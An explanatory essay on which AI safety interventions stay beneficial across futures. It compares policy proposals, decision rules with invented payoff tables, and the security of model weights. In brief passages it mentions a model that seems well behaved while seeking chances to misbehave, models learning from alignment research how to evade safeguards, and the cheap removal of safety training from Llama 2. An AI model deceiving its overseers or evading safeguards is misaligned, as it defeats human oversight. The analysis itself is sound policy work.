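# Candidates for robustly positive AI safety interventions and the case against each

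## What counts as a robustly positive intervention, and which have been proposed

In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, a robustly positive intervention is an action that leaves the world better off than inaction would across a wide range of plausible futures and assumptions. The idea appeals to people who disagree about where AI is heading but want to act now. Some expect machines to outperform the best humans at nearly everything within a few years, while others expect decades of gradual change, as with electricity. Their opinions about the danger differ just as widely. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), distinguishes three views of AI's trajectory and tells policymakers they must act despite the uncertainty.

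Six kinds of action often come up as candidates: protecting AI models from theft, building technical expertise inside governments, testing what models can do, training people for safety research, forecasting AI progress, and requiring companies to report incidents and disclose their safety practices. Critics have described how each could make matters worse.

### Basic terms

Most of the candidates concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who steals a copy of this file can run the model if they have enough computing hardware. An evaluation is a test of a model, and a capability evaluation tests what the model can do, especially whether it could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into computer networks.

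The sign of an action is whether its overall effect is good or bad, regardless of size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked, of any quantity we might try to change, whether we want more or less of it. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk given in Oxford, Bostrom (2014) argued that the answer is often much harder to find than it looks. Suppose a secretary in a computer science department sets up a mailing list so that colleagues don't have to type every address by hand. This takes almost no effort and saves everybody time. But a slightly more efficient department may also bring advanced AI slightly sooner, and Bostrom thought that this could be the mailing list's main effect on the world, and a bad one.

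That is a backfire story, a specific causal route by which a well-meant action makes the outcome worse. Even if the story is true, larger benefits may outweigh the harm, so it does not show whether the action is good or bad overall.

An intervention can also switch between looking good and looking bad several times as one considers more arguments. Bostrom gives the example of funding nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Funding looks good because of the medical and industrial uses, then bad because of the weapons, then good again because irresponsible people will otherwise develop it first. But if responsible people are already ahead, extra money only shortens the time left to prepare. And if nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, starting early lengthens that time. Bostrom went on to further considerations and saw no clear reason to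 think he had reached the last one.

Analysts have stricter concepts than the definition above. One is regret, which is how far an action falls short of the best available one in a given future. Another is the distinction between a goal worth reaching and a policy that reaches it.

### From Bostrom to Karnofsky

The last chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an early statement of the idea. Bostrom worried that well-intentioned work could prove counterproductive because the whole strategic situation was uncertain. He advised choosing problems that seem "robustly positive-value", meaning that solving them would help across a wide range of scenarios, and using means that are acceptable from a wide range of moral views. He also advised choosing problems with high elasticity, where one extra unit of effort makes a noticeable difference. Encouraging kindness is robustly positive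 but has low elasticity, because a few more people working on it would change very little.

Two objectives best met all of Bostrom's conditions: strategic analysis and capacity-building. Strategic analysis is the search for arguments that could change one's view of what is desirable. Capacity-building means recruiting people who care about safety and assembling a network of informed donors. Bostrom trusted capacity-building to be beneficial because people and money can be redirected when priorities change, whereas a solved technical problem stays solved, whether that turns out to be good or bad. He endorsed technical safety research more cautiously because some work that helps to control an AI system also helps to build one, and he warned that such work could easily do net harm.

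Bostrom was tentative even about the objectives he favoured. In the Oxford talk, he said that building civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely seems robustly desirable, but conceded that a new consideration might show it to be the wrong thing to do.

In the comments on *Superintelligence 29*, the last session of an online reading group on the book, one participant objected that choosing robust projects over those with the highest expected benefit sounds like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that usually leads to worse choices. The same participant also suggested a justification for the preference. If people tend to overestimate the good their projects do and underestimate the harm, they will overrate fragile projects in particular, and preferring robust ones corrects the error. This seems the more persuasive case for robustness, though Bostrom had not made it.

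The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky turned the idea into advice for individuals. In a series of essays he had argued that this could be the most important century in history, with a roughly even chance of transformative AI by 2060. Karnofsky (2021), in *Call to vigilance*, declined to end the series with the usual call to action, because too many questions about which actions help and which harm were still open. He instead advised readers to take whatever robustly good actions they could find and otherwise put themselves "in a better position to take important actions when the time comes". In practice that meant learning about AI and the relevant policy, steering a career towards them, and getting to know others who shared the concern, which is Bostrom's capacity-building applied to individuals.

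### Karnofsky's playbook

By 2023 Karnofsky was ready to name actions. He described them as a playbook and deliberately avoided the word plan. A plan suits a situation in which doing nothing means certain failure and several unlikely things must all go right. Karnofsky thought that humanity had a fair chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe even without much further effort from the people worried about one, so that each useful play would raise the odds independently of the rest. There were four categories:

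- **Alignment research**, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. A small success might be one convincing demonstration of a model that appears well behaved while it looks for chances to misbehave. A large one would be a cheap technique that still works on systems far beyond human ability.
- **Standards and monitoring.** Karnofsky imagined a crude voluntary standard under which a company may not release a model that seems able to copy itself and survive on its own, unless it can give strong assurances about security and alignment. Several companies sign up, and holdouts have more trouble attracting staff and customers. Later a government that wants to regulate hires the people who ran the scheme and copies their rules.
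- **A successful but careful AI company**, which could earn money for safety research and set practices for rivals to copy. With a lead of several months, it could put its own AI systems to work on safety.
- **Information security**, chiefly against the theft of powerful models.

Karnofsky argued that some success in any category would help a little and a lot of success would help a lot, even if the other categories went badly, though for security he could think of only a far-fetched example of a large win. His claim covers only what happens if an intervention succeeds, while most backfire stories are about attempts that go wrong. Karnofsky raised some of these himself. Standards might slow down the cautious companies and let the reckless ones overtake them. He called helping an AI company the trickiest and highest-downside item on the list, since such a company can do almost unlimited harm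 and outsiders have no reliable way to judge its leaders.

Karnofsky also disclosed a conflict of interest on that item. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He stated the equity explicitly only after readers complained that his original disclosure was too vague, and he declined to give the amount. He acknowledged that the conflict might affect his views. The argument for careful companies should still be judged on its merits, but readers have reason to examine it more closely than the other three.

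### Agreement between rival camps

Bostrom and Karnofsky both started from the premise that very powerful AI poses a danger. A harder test of robustness is whether people who reject that premise would support the same actions. In 2025, two groups of writers with opposing views tried to find out.

Both groups had published widely read work that April. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expected AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They warned that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if their view is right.

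In July 2025 members of both groups attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find few. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its long-range forecasts remain far apart. For "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well and at lower cost, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expected that people would still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The gap has probably grown since. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of software engineering at a leading AI company moved from late 2029 to mid-2028,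 and a later update made the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

On policy, though, they agreed on a good deal:

- Frontier developers should have to be open about their safety measures and publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate models both during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside researchers need legal safe harbours.
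- Governments should build the technical expertise to track AI and to evaluate models themselves, above all where national security is at stake.
- Alignment is unsolved and deserves research funding. Meanwhile AI systems should have no autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for them.

They also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, though not everyone worried about AI would agree. Their reasons for some of these shared positions still differ. Kapoor and Narayanan regard alignment as one useful safeguard among several. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it essential for strong AGI, because they expect the other safeguards to fail against systems much more capable than people. The two groups would fund the same research today but could easily disagree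 about how much to rely on it later.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, built a whole strategy on measures of this type. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, both of the legal research group LawAI, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They rest the case on four assumptions:

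1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, within ten years.
2. Profound uncertainty exists about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society can best capture the benefits while limiting the risks.
3. A technology that is this consequential, has both civilian and military uses, and matters for national security will inevitably require some government oversight.
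4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait until the capabilities arrive.

Winter and Bullock address readers who already grant the first assumption, and do not defend it. Their measures include reporting and transparency requirements, audits, whistleblower protection, secure information sharing, government and third-party evaluations, protection of model weights, and aggressive hiring of technical staff. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers because governments could abuse them.

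The proposal is "radical" in its budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit, arguing that a 5% chance of improving such a transition justifies the money even if there is a 95% chance of wasting it. This holds if the other 95% is only waste. If part of it is harm, the expected effect could be negative, and spending more would then make things worse. The case for lavish spending therefore depends on the measures being robustly positive to begin with. Winter and Bullock do tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, and they believe their own would burden innovation very little.

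Funders have adopted the same language. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney announced a new policy team at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in 2026 and said it should back moves that are "robustly good across as many timelines as possible". His examples include a larger technical staff for Congress, independent auditors, a reserve of engineers the government can call on, and a board to investigate AI accidents, like the one the US government already has for plane crashes. He sees "essentially no downside" to a well-funded and well-run Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and puts the cost at about $84 million a year.

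### The proposals compared

The table sets the five proposals against the six candidates.

| Candidate | *Superintelligence* (2014) | Karnofsky's playbook (2023) | Asterisk essay (2025) | Winter and Bullock (2026) | Watney (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Technical expertise in government | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing models | No | Yes, as part of standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
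| Training people for AI safety | Yes, as recruitment | In part, through jobs at a careful company | No, only funding for research | No, only government hiring | In part, as policy talent |
| Forecasting and tracking AI | In part, as strategic analysis | No | Yes, as tracking | No, and doubtful about prediction | Yes, as tracking |
| Incident reporting and disclosure | No | In part, as public safety explanations | Yes | Yes | In part, as accident investigation |

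No candidate appears on all five lists. Testing appears on four and is missing only from Bostrom's book, the oldest source. Recruiting people into the field was one of Bostrom's two main objectives, but later lists narrow it to hiring for particular institutions. The writers disagree more openly about forecasting. Winter and Bullock think governments have been terrible at predicting technology, which is a large part of why they want options kept open.

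It is harder to tell why the Asterisk essay omits weight security, because the essay gives no reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor later described nonproliferation (trying to keep dangerous AI from spreading) as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They may have doubted weight security too, or the subject may not have come up.

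The overlap between these lists is weak evidence that the measures would do good. The lists are not independent, because Watney quotes Winter and Bullock with approval, and the Asterisk group was writing down what its members agreed on, which left out contested items. The agreement is also only on general headings. "Transparency" covers anything from a one-page statement to a detailed technical filing, and a law can fail because of how it is drafted even if everyone supports the general idea. Most importantly, these writers are arguing about what should help, and none of them reports measuring whether it did.

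Agreement among specialists can also reverse quickly. Watney recalls that two or three years earlier, the consensus in AI safety favoured including alignment research in training data so that models would understand what people want from them. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because models can also learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes.

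## How to test an action against many possible futures

An action can help in one future and do harm in another, so anyone who calls it robustly positive needs a rule for weighing the futures against each other. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules. They often agree, but when they don't, the choice of rule can determine which action ranks highest.

### Three futures and three policies

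Suppose AI can develop in only three ways. In a plateau, progress slows. In an arms race, rival states compete and neglect safety. In a takeoff, AI systems automate AI research and improve very quickly. A government can do nothing, require a strict licence to train powerful models, or build capacity, for instance by hiring experts. The payoffs below are invented, and each one is how much better or worse the world turns out than if the government had done nothing.

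| Action | Plateau | Arms race | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict licensing | −6 | −2 | 10 |
| Capacity-building | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Write u(a, f) for the payoff of action a in future f. The simplest test is dominance over inaction. An action passes if

u(a, f) ≥ u(nothing, f) in every future f, and u(a, f) > u(nothing, f) in at least one.

Capacity-building passes the dominance test and licensing fails it. The test doesn't require anyone to estimate probabilities, so it appeals to people who disagree about where AI is heading. It is also slightly stricter than what most writers seem to mean by "robustly positive". But an action can pass by doing only a tiny amount of good in every future, and almost any action will probably fail if the list of futures is long enough, because it will do some harm in at least one of them.

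Expected value is the standard test when probabilities are available. Multiply each payoff by the probability p(f) of that future and add up the results:

EV(a) = Σ p(f) × u(a, f).

If the three futures are equally likely, capacity-building scores 3 and licensing about 0.67. Licensing never scores higher if the chance of takeoff is below 50%, and always does if it is above about 58%. Between those figures, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided between plateau and arms race. People who expect AI to take over AI research within a few years might well put the chance of takeoff above that range, and people who expect gradual change would put it far below, so the two groups could accept every number in the table and still choose different policies.

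Minimax regret does without probabilities. The regret of an action in a given future is the best payoff anyone could have had in that future minus the payoff of the action itself:

r(a, f) = max over all actions b of u(b, f), minus u(a, f).

The rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. In a plateau the best available payoff is 1, in an arms race 3 and in a takeoff 10, which gives these regrets:

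| Action | Plateau | Arms race | Takeoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Strict licensing | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Capacity-building | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Capacity-building again comes out best. A government that built capacity and then faced a takeoff would wish it had chosen licensing, so capacity-building is not strictly a "no-regret" action, though a policy paper might well call it one because it does no harm in any of the futures.

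The fourth test is satisficing, which means looking for results that are good enough. Set a threshold t and count the futures in which an action reaches it:

S(a) = the share of futures in which u(a, f) ≥ t.

The best action is the one that meets the threshold in the largest share of futures. With a threshold of 1, capacity-building succeeds in all three futures and licensing in only one. With a threshold of 6, licensing wins because neither of the other actions reaches 6 in any future. The result therefore depends on the threshold, and someone still has to decide what counts as good enough.

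### Adding a backfire story

Now suppose that when rivalry intensifies, the government moves its new AI experts into a military programme, and they make the arms race worse. The payoff of capacity-building in an arms race falls from 3 to −4, and everything else stays the same.

Capacity-building no longer beats doing nothing in every future, so it fails the dominance test, but it still minimises maximum regret. Doing nothing is now the best choice in an arms race, so capacity-building has a regret of 4 there and 5 in a takeoff. Its maximum regret is still 5, compared with 7 for licensing and 10 for doing nothing. Its arms-race payoff could fall to −7 before its maximum regret equalled that of licensing.

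With equal probabilities, capacity-building and licensing now tie at an expected value of about 0.67. If takeoff is impossible, capacity-building is worse on average than doing nothing whenever the chance of an arms race is above one in five. An action can therefore have the lowest maximum regret and still be harmful on average. Readers of policy papers could miss this difference, because "low-regret" and "robustly positive" sound like the same thing.

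### Objections to minimax regret

One complaint is that the rule is an extreme case of ambiguity aversion. Because it depends only on each action's largest regret, a future with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one with even odds. In effect, the decision-maker assumes whichever probabilities would make each action look worst. This can lead them to give up a large and likely benefit to avoid an unlikely disappointment. An analyst can leave the most far-fetched futures off the list, but must then judge which ones are too unlikely to matter, and the rule was meant to avoid such judgments.

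The result also depends on which actions are on the list. We can return to the original payoffs and add a worldwide halt to AI training, worth −12 in a plateau, −9 in an arms race and 14 in a takeoff. This raises the best possible payoff in a takeoff from 10 to 14, and the maximum regret of capacity-building from 5 to 9. Licensing stays at 7, so it now has the lowest maximum regret. Adding the halt changes the decision between the other two actions, even though nobody following the rule would choose the halt itself, which has a maximum regret of 13.

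Decision theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), they have recognised the weakness since the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 paper on the rule. One of the axioms from which the economist Jörg Stoye derived minimax regret limits the problem. Under it, a new option cannot change the choice between the old ones if, in every future, some old option does at least as well as the new one. The halt could change the choice only because it was the best action in a takeoff. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps a similar condition in a version of the rule for decisions made as data arrive.

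In AI policy, the options most likely to distort the comparison are therefore the drastic ones that would be ideal in one extreme scenario. A modest proposal can look better or worse depending on whether an analyst thinks to include them. Dominance and expected value don't have this problem, because adding a policy to the list doesn't change how any other two compare.

### Robust decision making

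Real policy problems have far more than three futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for such problems. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed that planners ask which actions today fit their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. The method relies heavily on computer simulation, but Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, stresses that the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

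David Robalino and Lempert used this method in an early study of when governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. They modeled an economy with varied energy users and used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of uncertain values to represent a space too large to explore. After narrowing the uncertainty to the five factors that mattered most, they compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two by their regret in each scenario. They found that subsidies could be worth adding if users had different preferences and either learned about new technologies by adopting them or faced technologies that became cheaper with scale. Finally, they went back to the larger space to look for futures that would overturn the recommendation.

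That final search is probably the part most worth copying in AI policy, because the analyst has to look for ways an action could backfire rather than defend a favourite scenario, as a conventional planner would.

In *Tough enough?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, philosophers then at Oxford, examined the decision rule behind the method. They took it to be a form of satisficing, in which one prefers the strategy that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. They had some sympathy for this rule but found several difficulties with it.

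Analysts who call a range of futures "wide" need a way to measure its width. Counting futures gives each one equal weight, which looks a lot like giving each one equal probability, and the method's supporters say they cannot assign probabilities. After the backfire story in the invented example, capacity-building reaches the threshold of 1 in two of three futures. If analysts split the arms race into four slightly different arms races, capacity-building reaches it in only two of six, although nothing about the world has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad saw a possible answer to this objection when analysts compare sets of probability estimates, because none of those estimates has to be the true one. They thought the objection was harder to answer when analysts count futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

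RAND's researchers also tend to define "good enough" by regret, which makes the result depend on the list of options again. Mogensen and Thorstad preferred a fixed threshold and supported it with an analogy to voting. Suppose 60% of voters want a mix of tax and subsidy and 40% want only the tax. If the ballot offers two versions of the mix, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. Letting people vote for every option they find acceptable mostly avoids this, as long as the ballot doesn't change what they find acceptable.

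They had another reason, more directly relevant to AI, which is that regret would be zero in a catastrophe nobody could have prevented. The payoffs in the table can also hide a catastrophe, because they measure only the difference from doing nothing. Suppose that without any action the world would stand at 30 in a plateau, 0 in an arms race and −20 in a takeoff, and that anything below −12 is a catastrophe. With the original payoffs, licensing raises the takeoff figure to −10 and so avoids catastrophe in every future. Capacity-building, the action that beats inaction in every future, raises it only to −15, which is still a catastrophe.

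There is no evidence yet that robust decision making leads to better long-term results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that existing studies look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools, and that the long-run effects of the decisions haven't happened yet.

### Outcome and implementation robustness

You can't tell from a payoff of −4 what went wrong. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025) offers a way to sort the possibilities, and credits the idea to Anni Leskelä. It calls an intervention robust to the extent that the argument for it doesn't depend on things that are unusually hard to estimate, including ways it could backfire that nobody has discovered yet.

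Every intervention has a target variable, which is the thing it tries to change. Outcome robustness means that changing this variable in the intended direction would be good on balance. Implementation robustness means that the intervention does change the variable in that direction, and does not also change other things whose harm might outweigh the gain. There are accordingly three routes to failure:

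1. The target is a mistake, and moving it as intended makes the world worse.
2. The intervention moves the target the wrong way.
3. The target moves as intended, but the intervention also changes something else, and that does more harm than the success does good.

DiGiovanni's example of a mistaken target comes from the far future. Much work on AI safety assumes that it would be better for humans to settle space than for a misaligned AI to do so. DiGiovanni thinks this is unclear, because both kinds of future cover so many possibilities. People who care mainly about the next few decades can set that example aside. Bostrom's mailing list, which may bring advanced AI sooner, is a smaller-scale example of the same problem.

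Safety work that makes AI companies complacent could raise the risk of an AI takeover, the risk it was meant to lower. Safety work could also lower that risk but raise another, such as the risk of a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. The invented example, in which experts end up in a military programme, is a failure of this second kind, because the government gained expertise but the arms race also sped up.

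DiGiovanni warns that it is easy to check one kind of robustness and forget the other. Karnofsky's case for his playbook, for instance, concerns only outcomes. The opposite mistake is to show only that a programme hits its target. An evaluator might count how many researchers a training scheme produced without checking what they went on to do.

The distinction makes the disagreement specific. Two people who both doubt a policy may have opposite reasons, and better design may address only one of them. But the distinction doesn't supply any payoffs, and a person who has checked all three routes may still have missed an effect that nobody could list.

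### How one think tank screened forty policies

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has carried out one of the few explicit attempts to screen AI policies for robustness. CFG's *AI Preparedness* (2026) starts from a list of more than forty policies for Europe and keeps twenty. The list came mostly from the centre's own earlier research, and so did the five scenarios:

- **Plateau:** progress meets diminishing returns.
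- **Big AI:** a few dominant companies control the most capable systems.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete and put safety second.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to cooperate.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate their own research and development.

Seven staff members independently rated each policy from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation. They also judged how it would perform in each scenario, including any in which it might be counterproductive, then stated their overall confidence and picked their ten favourites. The centre kept the policies that did well across scenarios, giving extra weight to those with both high confidence and many top-ten votes. If three or more staff members saw significant downside risks in particular scenarios, or thought a policy's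 value depended heavily on which scenario occurred, the centre flagged the policy as potentially controversial but did not disqualify it for that reason.

The twenty actions that passed the test include hiring AI experts into government, funding basic safety research and building a high-security data centre. Others, such as creating a unified European capital market, have little to do directly with safety.

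CFG describes each policy's robustness in words. It calls hiring experts essential in a takeoff or an arms race, vital for diplomacy, important under Big AI and still valuable in a plateau, though the stakes are lower there. This ranks how useful the policy would be, without considering how it might do harm. CFG also judges policies by their effect on Europe's strategic position, which isn't the same as global safety. It rates new research agencies as critical in an arms race partly because states would need them for military applications. Someone worried about the race itself might count that as a harm.

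CFG also warns governments against picking only the policies they like. A jointly run European AI laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, would need computing power that depends on another proposal. Europe's leverage over the semiconductor trade would lack credibility if Europe still depended on others for energy. CFG thinks adopting only part of the package could leave Europe with fragmented capabilities that cannot compete.

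This is hard to reconcile with the scoring, because the evaluators rated policies one at a time, and CFG acknowledges that its framework doesn't capture how one policy's value depends on the others. Partial adoption is also the most likely result, since neither the European Commission nor any national government can carry out the whole programme alone, and CFG rates the political prospects of some items, including the capital market, as low. A proper test would compare the packages that governments could plausibly adopt, although twenty policies allow more than a million combinations.

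CFG says it relied on expert judgment and calls the scores indicative. The seven scorers share an employer, a set of scenarios and a reading list, so they will tend to overlook the same things. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent people. The scores also record what people expect a policy to do and can't show whether those expectations are right. They are still useful as a filter, since a policy that looks harmful even to sympathetic colleagues probably deserves closer examination.

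### The argument for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reach similar policies without scoring anything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they begin with a dilemma. If superintelligence is coming, it may be wise to keep powerful AI in few hands. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy concentrates economic power and makes society more fragile. Making powerful AI widely available avoids those harms but may be unwise if superintelligence is coming.

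They argue that a compromise between the two views is unlikely to work, because the views call for opposite measures. They think expected value doesn't help either, because nobody has a reference class of similar events or a precise model from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and even the direction of a policy's effects can be uncertain. They also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

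What remains is to prefer policies that are "helpful, or at least not harmful" if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. This is close to the dominance test, with two futures in place of three. Narayanan and Kapoor think that resilience passes it. Resilience is the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and building it means acting beforehand so that a shock does less damage when it comes. They sort such measures into four groups:

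- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the technical and institutional capacity for later decisions, through research on risks, transparency rules, government expertise and public understanding of AI.
- Direct protections such as early warning systems, defences against known risks, reporting of harmful events, and legal cover for researchers and whistleblowers.
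- Spreading AI and authority more widely, through open models, competition and several regulators in place of one.

They call the measures in the first three groups "no regret" and admit that those in the last could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still pursue the measures in the last group, but cautiously, and be ready to change course.

"No regret" is meant loosely here: these measures help in either future, though others might help more. If superintelligence arrives in five years, money spent on AI literacy may look like a poor choice even though it harmed nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor also sort the measures into groups by argument alone, and they don't examine one by one the ways that transparency or government expertise could backfire.

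Their comparison with nonproliferation is more concrete. In the follow-up essay, published in May 2026 and also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that nuclear controls could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, while AI's core techniques are widely known. Restrictions might delay proliferation by a few months, but a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could then undo them, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. By contrast, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

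That supports resilience as a goal, but governments may not achieve it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for being good at this. They saw no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. In DiGiovanni's terms, resilience is more plausibly outcome robust than implementation robust.

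*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the premise behind the policies but accepts the policies themselves. It argues that they may be correct precisely because AI is abnormal and the West cannot risk slowing its defences while adversaries improve their attacks. However, the post also argues that the United States and the West should keep control of the technology's direction, and a government with that aim might build its defences in a way that speeds up the race.

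### Four questions for each candidate

The tests need payoffs, and for most AI policies nobody has credible ones. It is still possible to ask what the payoffs would depend on. Four questions apply to each of the six candidates:

1. **Which variable does it move?** "Safety" is too vague. Protecting model weights is meant to lower the chance of theft, and a forecasting project is meant to make decision-makers' beliefs more accurate. Once the variable is clear, one can ask whether more or less of it would be good in a plateau, an arms race and a takeoff.
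2. **Does it move that variable?** A law may require incident reports and receive hardly any. Here evidence can often settle the matter, at least in part.
3. **What else does it move?** Most backfire stories belong here, so one has to ask how likely and how large each side effect would be.
4. **Compared with what?** Doing nothing really means whatever companies and other governments would have done anyway. An action can improve on that and still be a worse use of the same people and money than something else on the list.

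## Protecting model weights from theft

Experts disagree about whether anyone can stop the most capable attackers from copying a frontier developer's model. It is also unclear how much a theft would change, since anyone can download models only a few months behind the best.

### What a thief gains and still needs

Developers spend heavily on computing power, data and research to produce a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) quotes training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now long out of date. A thief gets the weights without paying these costs, and can use the model without anyone monitoring that use or being able to cut off access.

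A thief who has the weights still has to run the model. According to RAND, this requires computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that determines how the weights fit together. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief also needs skilled staff to get a very large model working on unfamiliar hardware without the developer's own tools and software, which are not in the stolen file.

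How much computing power a thief needs to run a stolen model depends on what the thief wants to do with it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had the weights of its own Kimi K3 model but stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling it in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But a criminal gang that only wants to break into a few companies needs far less computing power than a business with millions of customers.

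### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with guns. It then defined five security levels, based on which attackers a system at each level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example | One typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist hacker | Multifactor authentication |
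| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A skilled hacker who puts moderate effort into many targets | Storing weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee | Letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | An intelligence agency on a routine assignment | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
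| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A team that such a state assigns to one target | Complete isolation from outside networks, except for copies in use |

The levels describe results, so a company can adopt every measure on RAND's list and still fall short if the measures don't work. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist. Its definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most such attacks.

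### Where developers stand

The leading companies' published safety policies call for less security than SL5. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy recommended roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do, reserving SL4 for models that carry out AI research almost without people. Anthropic said it had reached a standard that protects against most attackers, but not against state programmes aimed specifically at the company or against some insiders. It promised protection against states at its next level but left the measures to be specified later. OpenAI described good security practices without saying which attackers they should stop.

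Outsiders' estimates are not much more precise. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, guessed in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart gave a slightly higher estimate in a later talk, *Security*: most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and a few might have started on SL4. Companies have good reason to keep the details secret, so nobody outside can check.

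*Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, a group that is building prototypes for SL5, the top security level, and trying to turn it into a standard that companies could adopt. The paper adds that the companies' own security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development.

### How security is supposed to reduce risk

Each additional group that holds a dangerous model increases the chance of misuse or a serious accident, so even imperfect security helps. If a company can stop criminals and most governments but not the two or three best state agencies, few possible thieves remain, and those states have their own reasons to keep the model away from terrorists.

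Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can monitor customers and cut them off. For a few hundred dollars, Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. A thief could do the same to a stolen model, and the developer could not intervene.

The third argument is that preventing theft protects the time available for safety work. The careful company in Karnofsky's playbook needs its lead for this work, and it has no lead if a rival can copy each model as soon as it exists. Ladish adds that people willing to steal a model will probably be less careful with it than its developer. That matters most for a model that may be misaligned, because plans to safely get useful work from such a model depend on cautious handling.

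All this supports weight security only if a thief could not soon get an equally good model another way and tighter security does not make rivalry or the concentration of power much worse.

### Can anyone stop the best attackers?

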